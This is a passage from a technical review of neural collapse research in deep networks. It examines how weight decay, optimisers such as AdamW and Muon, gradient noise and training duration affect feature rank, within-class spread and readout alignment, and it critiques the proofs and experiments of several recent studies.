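Shared weights cause a more serious difficulty. In a network, the feature tangent kernel multiplies the label force WᵀRᵀ and mixes both samples and feature coordinates, so the result can have rank above C even if decay is perfectly uniform. Consider a network whose features are a linear function of the layer below, Φ = VZ. With weight decay λ on V, a stationary point satisfies

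V = (1/λ) WᵀRᵀZᵀ,

so V has rank at most C and the theorem survives. If the features are ReLU(VZ) instead, the entries of WᵀRᵀ that belong to inactive units drop out of this formula. Deleting entries from a matrix can raise its rank, and the bound no longer follows. Jacot and colleagues needed an extra linear layer for a closely related reason.

Li and Huang try to close the gap with a theorem that a positive definite tangent kernel leaves the steady states unchanged. In the theorem, the tangent kernel multiplies the whole gradient, including the decay term, but in their derivation it multiplies only the label force.

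The choice of optimiser also changes the spectrum. Li and Huang analyse an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that keeps the singular vectors of each gradient matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. The rank bound still holds. With step size η, the equation for one label direction becomes

dk/dt = 2η√k − 2μk,

and its stable solution is k = (η/μ)², whatever the value of σ. With η = 3 and μ = 1, the class of 100 samples and the class of one sample would both get the eigenvalue 9, so no class would vanish. In practice Muon acts on weight matrices, and the paper does not test this prediction in a network.

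### Gradient noise

Real training computes each gradient on a small batch of samples, which adds noise. Li and Huang argue that this noise cannot undo rank compression, because it acts only in a few directions related to the task.

Part of the argument is sound. On any batch, the gradient with respect to the features is Wᵀ times a matrix of errors, so at each step the noise moves every feature vector only within the span of the C readout rows. Decay removes the feature components outside that span because nothing replenishes them.

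The paper's stronger claim about K, that the covariance of its noise has rank at most 2C, is not true in general. Each noise matrix has rank at most 2C, but different batches produce different matrices, and together these can spread over at least as many dimensions as there are samples. The proof assumes that the errors of a batch, with zeros for all other samples, stay in the column space of R, but they can fall outside it. With one output, four samples and R = (1, 1, 1, 1), a batch that contains only the first sample gives (4, 0, 0, 0), which is not a multiple of R.

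The distinction matters for collapse because noise inside the readout's span can still separate samples of the same class. In the example with n = 100 and λ = μ = 1, the label force on each feature has length 0.3 and balances an equal decay. If each batch holds a tenth of the data, a sample's feature receives a force of length 3 in one step out of ten on average and only decays in the others. With the readout held fixed, the force always points along the readout row of the sample's class, so the features of a class stay on one ray while their lengths fluctuate. The rank bound still holds, but the varying lengths disturb NC1.

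### Tests in regression

The kernel equation also applies to regression, with the kernel of the targets in place of YYᵀ. It predicts that the rank of K equals the number of target directions with σ > λμ, and that its eigenvalues follow the square-root formula.

The formula had been tested in another form before Li and Huang derived it. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) solved the free-feature model for regression and found that WWᵀ should be proportional to Σ^(1/2) − γ^(1/2)I, where Σ is the covariance of the targets and γ is a constant. This is the same law because λWᵀW = μΦΦᵀ at a steady state, so the non-zero eigenvalues of WWᵀ equal μk/λ.

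The researchers trained networks on six datasets: three of simulated robot movement, two of simulated driving and one of faces with ages. In all six, the features shrank onto a subspace with as many dimensions as there were targets, the readout rows came to span the same subspace, and WWᵀ approached the predicted form. The last result is weaker than it appears. Two of the datasets have a single target, for which WWᵀ is one number and its normalised form is always 1. The three with two targets do test whether WWᵀ has the eigenvectors of Σ, but the researchers chose γ to fit each trained network, and that choice can match any ratio of eigenvalues above a minimum. Only Hopper, a robot dataset with three targets, tests the square root.

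*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* followed in March 2026 and tested the rank prediction directly, using targets whose rank is lower than the number of targets. The first dataset, SGEMM, records the running time of 240,000 configurations of a matrix-multiplication program on a graphics processor. Its four targets are repeated measurements of the same quantity, so their rank is effectively one. The paper trained an eight-layer fully connected network on 80% of this data for 200 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.001. The second dataset was synthetic, with 10,000 random inputs in 20 dimensions. A random network with hidden layers of two units produced ten targets of rank two, and a ten-layer network of width 1,024 learned them.

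In both cases, the rank of the features in the network's upper layers matched the rank of the targets rather than the number of targets. Almost all the feature variance lay in the top direction for SGEMM and in the top two directions for the synthetic data. The stable rank of the features, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of K divided by the largest, settled at the stable rank of the targets.

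This agrees with the kernel equation but could have another cause, since weight decay on a stack of eight or ten layers favours low rank by itself. The square-root formula also predicts that the stable ranks of the targets and features differ when the target spectrum is uneven. For example, with target eigenvalues of 100 and 25 and a very small λμ, the stable rank would be 1.25 for the targets and 1.5 for the features. The difference would be small for a target spectrum with one dominant direction, like that of SGEMM.

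The experiments with different weight decays raise the same puzzle as Li and Huang's figure. A ResNet-18 trained on a driving dataset for 250 epochs collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005 but not with 0.0005, 0.00005 or zero, although all four networks reached a low loss. The run had about 78,000 steps at an initial learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, or at most 7,800 units of gradient-flow time. Over that time, a weight subject only to decay would keep at least 68% of its size at a decay of 0.00005 and practically nothing at 0.005. The run was therefore far too short to show the steady state at 0.00005. At 0.0005, whether it was long enough depends on when the learning rate dropped. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained for more epochs when weight decay was very small, and saw collapse appear at small positive values but not at zero.

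Low rank did not always require weight decay. On SGEMM, the feature variance outside the target direction fell towards zero in the last layers even in networks trained with little or no decay. Only the alignment between the weights and the features required a decay of 0.001. On the synthetic data, a large decay produced collapsed layers but also raised training and test loss, as expected once λμ begins to remove or weaken directions of the targets.

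Other regression networks compress their features in ways the kernel equation cannot produce. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) used the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the features locally. On Swimmer, a robot dataset with two targets, the targets had dimension 2.00, but the features of a strongly collapsed network lay along a one-dimensional curve that bent through a plane. At a steady state of the free-feature model with the squared loss, Φ is a linear function of the targets, so it can map a two-dimensional set of targets to another two-dimensional set or to a straight line, but not to a curve. Because the curve needs two directions in K, rank and effective dimension do not capture this compression. On Halfcheetah, with six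 targets of estimated dimension 5.27, the features of one collapsed network had dimension 3.6 but filled about five linear directions.

Networks with this extra compression, whose features had a lower dimension than the targets, had higher training and test errors. When the features had a higher dimension than the targets, test error was lowest near the target dimension if samples were few or targets were noisy, but it kept falling as the feature dimension rose if there was plenty of clean data. Dong and colleagues describe the relation as a correlation. They varied the dimension through weight decay, dropout and depth, which also affect training in other ways.

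## 2025–2026: What decides whether and when collapse sets in

In the gradient-flow models with weight decay, collapse almost always occurs eventually, and the strength of the decay determines how long it takes. In Li and Huang's kernel equation, for example, the within-class eigenvalues shrink at rate 2μ. Experiments published since 2025 have tested these predictions in ordinary training and show that the optimiser also matters, and that a network can have some of the four properties of collapse without the others.

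### Two ways to apply weight decay

The theories use coupled weight decay, which adds the gradient of the weight-decay penalty, λW, to the gradient of the loss. With decoupled decay, the optimiser processes only the loss gradient and then shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate.

Coupled and decoupled weight decay are identical for plain gradient descent. They differ for Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Adam applies this division to coupled decay along with the loss gradient, but not to decoupled decay. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay.

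Zhao and colleagues compared optimisers by training ResNet-9 and VGG-9 networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. They tested both kinds of weight decay with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Signum, which follows only the sign of the averaged gradient. With three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay strengths, this made 3,888 runs of 200 epochs. They analysed the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99% training accuracy.

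### The sum of the readout rows

They introduced NC0 because they could analyse it exactly. It is the length of Wᵀ1, the sum of the readout rows, divided by the number of features. The centred class means always add up to zero, so if the readout rows line up with them (NC3), the rows must also add up to zero, relative to their size. A large NC0 is therefore evidence against NC3, but not against NC1 or NC2, which depend only on the features.

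The cross-entropy loss never changes this sum, because its gradient with respect to each sample's scores is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Both add up to 1, so the changes to the rows cancel. Only weight decay acts on the sum, and with decoupled decay SGD multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step. This holds for any data and any network below the readout. With coupled decay, momentum β also accumulates the decay term, so for small ηλ the sum shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, ten times faster than with decoupled decay when β = 0.9.

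The runs fit the formula well. Zhao and colleagues followed the set-up of the 2020 study. With that study's learning rate and weight decay, decoupled decay should leave 31% of the initial sum after 200 epochs on FashionMNIST, and the measured value was 31%. Coupled decay should leave about 0.001%, and the measured value was 0.012%. Rounding errors may explain this small excess.

Without weight decay, NC0 stays constant under the formula. This does not make collapse impossible, as Zhao and colleagues conclude it does, because NC0 depends on the scale of W. In the setting where Ji and colleagues found collapse without weight decay, W grows without limit, so a constant NC0 becomes negligible relative to W. The same problem affects any run in which NC0 and W grow together. Zhao and colleagues also tried dividing NC0 by the size of W, but this made little difference in the runs with weight decay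 that they checked.

NC0 is also specific to cross-entropy. Under the squared loss without a bias, the optimal readout rows are orthogonal, so the norm of their sum equals the Frobenius norm of W even though the features have collapsed completely.

### Why AdamW keeps a surplus

Adam without averaging follows the sign of the gradient, and this simplified version shows the effect of coupling. Zhao and colleagues fix the features at a perfect simplex frame, with one feature vector per class, and train only the readout, starting from zero.

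With decoupled decay, every step raises the weights on the diagonal of W by η and lowers all the others by η, until the decay balances these steps. The final weights are 1/λ on the diagonal and −1/λ elsewhere. With ten classes, every column sums to −8/λ, and any two readout rows have a cosine of 0.6, whereas NC3 requires −0.11.

With coupled decay, λW enters before the sign is taken. As the loss gradient shrinks and the weights grow, the decay term flips some of the signs, and the weights settle where the loss gradient and the decay cancel. The columns then add up to zero. NC0 rises at first and falls later, and the proof requires a learning rate that decreases to zero on a suitable schedule. (A summary table in the paper gives the two results the wrong way round.)

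The features in the theorem have collapsed from the start, so it does not show that AdamW prevents rank compression. NC3 fails, but the surplus in W is the same for every class and lies in a direction where the features have no component, so the network's outputs match those of a perfectly aligned readout.

In a ResNet-9 on FashionMNIST, with the same settings for every optimiser, the final measures were:

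| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD | decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Signum | decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Comparing coupled and decoupled weight decay at equal settings is unfair, because momentum makes coupled decay effectively the stronger of the two. When Zhao and colleagues selected the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimiser, the gap between the two forms of SGD disappeared. The selected AdamW run used a weight decay of 5, ten thousand times the 0.0005 common with SGD. It had an NC1 of 0.01 and the lowest NC2 of the selected runs, 0.14, but its NC3 was 0.49 and its NC0 was 8.09. AdamW can therefore produce a collapsed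 feature kernel with a readout that does not match it, which Zhao and colleagues call partial neural collapse.

Training for 2,000 epochs improved NC1 and NC2 for AdamW at some decay strengths but barely changed NC0 and NC3. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same contrast between Adam and AdamW. The pattern was less clear in a small vision transformer because NC0 rose and then fell with stronger decay under both optimisers.

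To isolate the effect of coupling, they trained ResNet-9s on MNIST with a fixed total weight decay of 0.0005, divided in varying proportions between the coupled and decoupled forms. As the coupled share grew, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. This agrees with Hui and colleagues, who doubted that collapse on the training set explains good performance on new data.

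The free-feature theorems concern the minima of a penalised loss. Adam with coupled decay can settle at such a minimum, so the theorems are consistent with the collapse that Zhu and colleagues observed with this optimiser in 2021. AdamW generally settles elsewhere, so the theorems do not apply to it. Gradient flow has no adaptive rescaling, so proofs that rely on it do not cover the difference between the two optimisers.

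### Momentum and missing weight decay

Momentum strengthened collapse more than its effect on the loss would suggest. Two runs with a weight decay of 0.005 and momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss, but the higher-momentum run was clearly more collapsed. Theories in which fitting and collapse have separate time scales can explain this. Momentum lengthens the effective step by 1/(1 − β), so the second run covered about three times as much gradient-flow time. Both runs had finished fitting long before, but collapse was still in progress.

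Without weight decay, a ResNet-9 trained by SGD for 2,000 epochs reached an NC1 of about 0.2, compared with 0.02 in the best run with decay after 200 epochs. Ten times more training lowered the collapse measures only slightly. This slow decline fits the free-feature result that collapse without a penalty proceeds like 1/log t, and doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues accept that collapse might still appear in the limit, but consider weight decay essential in training of practical length.

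### What within-class spread does to test error

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connected collapse with two late changes in training, grokking (the delayed rise in test accuracy) and the gradual loss of input information not needed to predict the label. The information bottleneck theory of learning predicts the second change.

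Both of their bounds use the within-class variance over the whole input distribution, not only over the training samples. Let v_c be this variance for class c, p_c the frequency of the class, and m_ck the distance from the mean feature of class c to the boundary with class k, set to zero if the mean is on the wrong side. Then

test error ≤ Σ_c p_c Σ_{k≠c} 1/(1 + m_ck²/v_c).

The proof applies Cantelli's inequality to each pair of classes and adds up the resulting bounds. The inequality limits how often a random variable can lie far to one side of its mean.

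For ten equally frequent classes in a simplex frame with an aligned readout, the bound on the error becomes 9/(1 + 0.556/NC1), where NC1 is the trace ratio on new data. This guarantees an error below 1.7% when NC1 is 0.001 and below 16% when it is 0.01. At 0.1 the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. The bound is loose because it includes the spread in every direction, while only the spread across a class boundary causes mistakes.

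For the second bound, they add Gaussian noise of relative size σ to the features, because a deterministic network with continuous features can carry infinite information about its input. If the features are rescaled so that the longest vector has length 1, the information that the noisy features hold about the input beyond the label is at most the average within-class variance divided by 2σ². The analyst chooses σ, so the trend of this bound during training is more informative than its value.

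A network's collapse is visible only on its training data, so the argument also needs a link from training variance to population variance. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the two differ by at most a measure of the network's complexity times a factor that falls roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per class. In their main experiment, n was about 100. Even if every constant hidden in the bound were 1, the bound would exceed 1, the largest value the rescaled variance can take. The theorem therefore supports the link for very large samples but guarantees nothing in that experiment. It is compatible with Hui and colleagues' finding that, at a fixed sample size, longer training does not remove the spread on new data.

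Collapse on the training set is not sufficient for low test error, as the ResNet-18 that Nam and colleagues trained on shuffled labels illustrates.

### Fitting and collapse on separate time scales

The timing theorem extends the proof by Jacot and colleagues that weight decay balances the last two layers, under the same assumptions. At learning rate η, the penalised loss falls below a chosen level ε₁ after about log(1/ε₁)/η steps. The within-class variance on the training set, divided by the largest squared feature length, becomes comparable to ε₁ + ε₂ after about log(1/ε₂)/(λη) steps. Only the second time depends on the weight decay λ, so with λ = 0.01 collapse may take about a hundred times longer than fitting.

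Both times are upper limits. The theorem guarantees collapse by the later time but does not prove that collapse takes that long. The four-sample example with an extra linear layer does have an exact delay, and Li and Huang's equation gives the same separation for free features. The theory of Seleznova and colleagues has no weight decay and cannot produce this kind of delay.

To observe the delay, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images for 300,000 steps with AdamW, starting from weights eight times their usual size. The network fitted the training images early, when the features of new images from each class were still widely spread. The training features contracted much later, and test accuracy rose at the same time. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier, and the pattern held on average over five seeds and on FashionMNIST.

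The delay is about as long as one would expect from weight decay alone. In one run the learning rate was 0.001 and the decay 0.01, so AdamW would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by a factor of e in 100,000 steps. By step 100,000 the training features of each class had drawn together, and test accuracy was 88%. Even with AdamW, the classes shrank and their means had nearly equal strength, which agrees with the partial collapse that Zhao and colleagues found.

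The large initial weights were important for the delay. A convolutional network with only its fully connected weights initialised eight times larger had small within-class spread as soon as it fitted the training set, and its test accuracy rose together with its training accuracy. A one-layer vision transformer did not grok either. Its test accuracy followed the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, but not the rescaled within-class variance, because the class centres were still separating. On three text datasets, the rescaled variance peaked as a small transformer fitted the data and then fell, with a gradual gain in test accuracy on two of them. An upper bound on the time to collapse is compatible with all these outcomes, so it cannot be used to predict which networks will show a delay.

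The experiments also do not show that the contraction caused the gain in accuracy, since weight decay changed both. In a concurrent study, *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, collapse came before generalisation. Sakamoto and Sato attribute the difference to that study's measure of collapse, which also improves when the class centres move apart, as they do while the network fits its training data.

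The evidence on information is weaker. Sakamoto and Sato compressed the features to four dimensions before estimating how much information they held, and some estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be. A second measure of dependence fell together with the within-class variance. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary initial weights showed a similar decline late in training.

### The length of the features at onset

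In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) looked for a simple quantity that marks the onset of collapse. Rupa trained the standard network, which had five hidden layers of 512 units, on MNIST using Adam with coupled weight decay, first with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with the squared loss. Rupa defined the onset as the first epoch at which the trace ratio NC1 fell below 0.01, or below 0.05 for networks that could not reach 0.01, and recorded the average length of the feature vectors at that epoch. The mean squared length is Tr K/N, so the average length tracks the overall scale of the kernel, which does not affect NC1.

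In 12 runs of this kind with different widths, depths and decay strengths, the average feature length at the onset of collapse was 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.07. By then, the features were about 25 times shorter than at epoch 10. For a ResNet-20, the length at onset was 5.87 on MNIST, 1.68 on FashionMNIST and 1.52 on CIFAR-10. The effect of architecture therefore depends on the dataset. The free-feature model cannot predict this dependence because it includes neither architecture nor dataset.

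Rupa then tested whether the length causes collapse. At the end of the cross-entropy phase, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, with three seeds for each case:

| Factor | Feature length after rescaling | Epoch of onset | Feature length at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 317 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 287 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 317 | 1.05 |

The length returned to nearly the same value from all three starting points, and the differences in onset were not statistically significant. Rupa concludes that the value is an attractor of the training dynamics, not a trigger of collapse. In all 12 runs the length fell below its onset value before NC1 reached the cutoff, on average 75 epochs earlier, but it did not predict collapse any earlier than the training loss or the gradient norm did.

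Layer balance gives a reason to expect this return, because weight decay gradually erases differences in scale between neighbouring layers. The result conflicts with using the conserved matrix E of Seleznova and colleagues to describe such training, because if E were conserved, the division of scale between readout and features would always depend on the starting point.

Rupa also derives a length of about 0.95 from a free-feature model with ten classes and finds that weight decay hardly affects it. The agreement with 1.05 is probably accidental, because the calculation applies the feature penalty once per class, while MNIST has about 6,000 images per class. If the penalty applies to every image and the two penalties are equal, Li and Huang's formula gives a squared length of about 1/√n for n images per class, or a length of 0.11. The insensitivity to weight decay is a sounder prediction,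 because under this formula the length depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two penalties and barely changes if they rise together.

The measured onset of collapse depends on the cutoff. ReLU networks had an average length of 1.81 when NC1 first fell below 0.05 and 1.08 when it first fell below 0.01. Because the length was still falling, values recorded at different cutoffs are not comparable. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, the ResNet-20 runs met the criterion only at the last logged epoch. None of the three optimiser settings tried on CIFAR-100 produced collapse. Most conditions had three seeds.

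Truong and Phan repeated the MNIST protocol with five seeds, guessing the batch size and part of the learning-rate schedule. Collapse set in between epochs 335 and 360, about 50 epochs later than in Rupa's baseline. The feature length was between 0.89 and 0.95, about 15% shorter than in that baseline. It again varied little within one set-up, but its value shifted with details of training.

### A usable range of weight decay

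Rupa varied the weight decay over a factor of 50, with three seeds at each strength:

| Weight decay | Runs that collapsed | Epochs from the switch of loss to onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 of 3 | 180 |
| 0.00005 | 3 of 3 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 97 |
| 0.0005 | 0 of 3 | NC1 stalled near 0.03 |

The time to collapse only halved between the first and third rows, whereas the gradient-flow theories, in which it is inversely proportional to λ, predict a tenfold fall. A likely reason is Adam with coupled decay. Once the loss gradient of a weight is close to zero, only the decay term λw remains, and Adam divides it by its own typical size, so the step is about η whatever the value of λ. Under AdamW the same weight would shrink by a fraction ηλ per step, and the time would depend on λ as the theories predict.

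The stall at 0.0005 is harder to explain. In the free-feature model with the squared loss, a stronger feature penalty only speeds up collapse, until the penalties shrink the features to zero. The theorem by Jacot and colleagues is compatible with a stall but doesn't predict one, because it guarantees a small NC1 only when λ and the learning rate are small. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, stronger decay generally improved the collapse measures until the network no longer trained. Rupa's upper limit may therefore be specific to this network, schedule and optimiser.

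Cross-entropy alone did not bring the network to the cutoff. In a single 600-epoch run, NC1 stayed between about 0.08 and 0.13, although training accuracy passed 99% by epoch 20. The features remained 11 to 25 units long. The free-feature theorems allow this, because they set no useful limit on how long an actual network takes to collapse. One obstacle may be that cross-entropy leaves feature length free, as Koromilas and colleagues describe. One run with one learning-rate schedule can't show how long collapse would have taken.

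### When the rank falls

In these runs, whether the kernel loses rank before or during collapse also depends on the measure. In the three networks whose spectra Truong and Phan compared, the participation ratio was 7.0–8.0 at the end of the cross-entropy phase and 7.6–7.8 at the onset of collapse, both close to the C − 1 = 9 of a simplex frame. But the number of singular values above 10⁻⁴ of the largest fell from 105–138 to 45–50.

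Much of their conclusion, that the squared-loss phase mainly removed a weak tail, follows from arithmetic. Since Tr K² is at least (Tr P_B K)²/(C − 1), the participation ratio of the centred kernel can never exceed

(C − 1)(1 + NC1)²,

where NC1 is the trace ratio. In Rupa's baseline NC1 was about 0.1 at epoch 200, so the participation ratio could be at most 10.9. A value near nine was unavoidable by then, and it leaves almost nothing for the collapse phase to reduce.

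The same bound helps date any fall in the participation ratio before Truong and Phan's first checkpoint. Rupa's baseline had an NC1 of about 0.3 at epoch 10, when training accuracy reached 100%, so its participation ratio was at most 15 by then. Any large fall in this network therefore happened during the first ten epochs, while the network was fitting its data. The size of the fall is unknown because neither study reports the participation ratio before training, and random features of MNIST images might already have a low one.

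Several theories predict this order. In the analyses by Mixon and colleagues and by Li and Huang, the label directions grow first, so the participation ratio settles early and a strict count of eigenvalues falls much later, if at all. Baratin and colleagues saw a related early fall in the entropy-based rank of a different matrix, the tangent kernel. The Bayesian kernel theories do not predict an order.

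The cause of the later pruning is less certain, because Truong and Phan changed the loss between their two checkpoints and have no comparison run that continued with cross-entropy. The squared loss, further weight decay or the falling learning rate could each have removed the tail. The pruning was also incomplete at onset, when 45 to 50 directions still passed the threshold. The study covers one architecture, one dataset and three seeds, and no other study in this report follows the spectrum of K from the start of training through collapse.

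The early fall is also unlikely to be universal. Sakamoto and Sato trained fully connected networks from large initial weights, which favour lazy training. These networks kept a wide spread within each class long after they had fitted the data. Sakamoto and Sato did not measure rank, but a large NC1 removes the upper limit on the participation ratio, so the dominant part of the kernel could have become low-dimensional much later in those networks.

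Truong and Phan also found that NC2 and NC3 reached a minimum and then rose in all five networks. By the last epoch, NC2 was 6% to 24% above its minimum and NC3 was 5% to 22% above. They give no cause. A solvable cross-entropy model by Garrod and colleagues can temporarily move away from the simplex, but only with eight or more classes and special starting points. None of the convergence proofs for the squared loss predicts such a rise.
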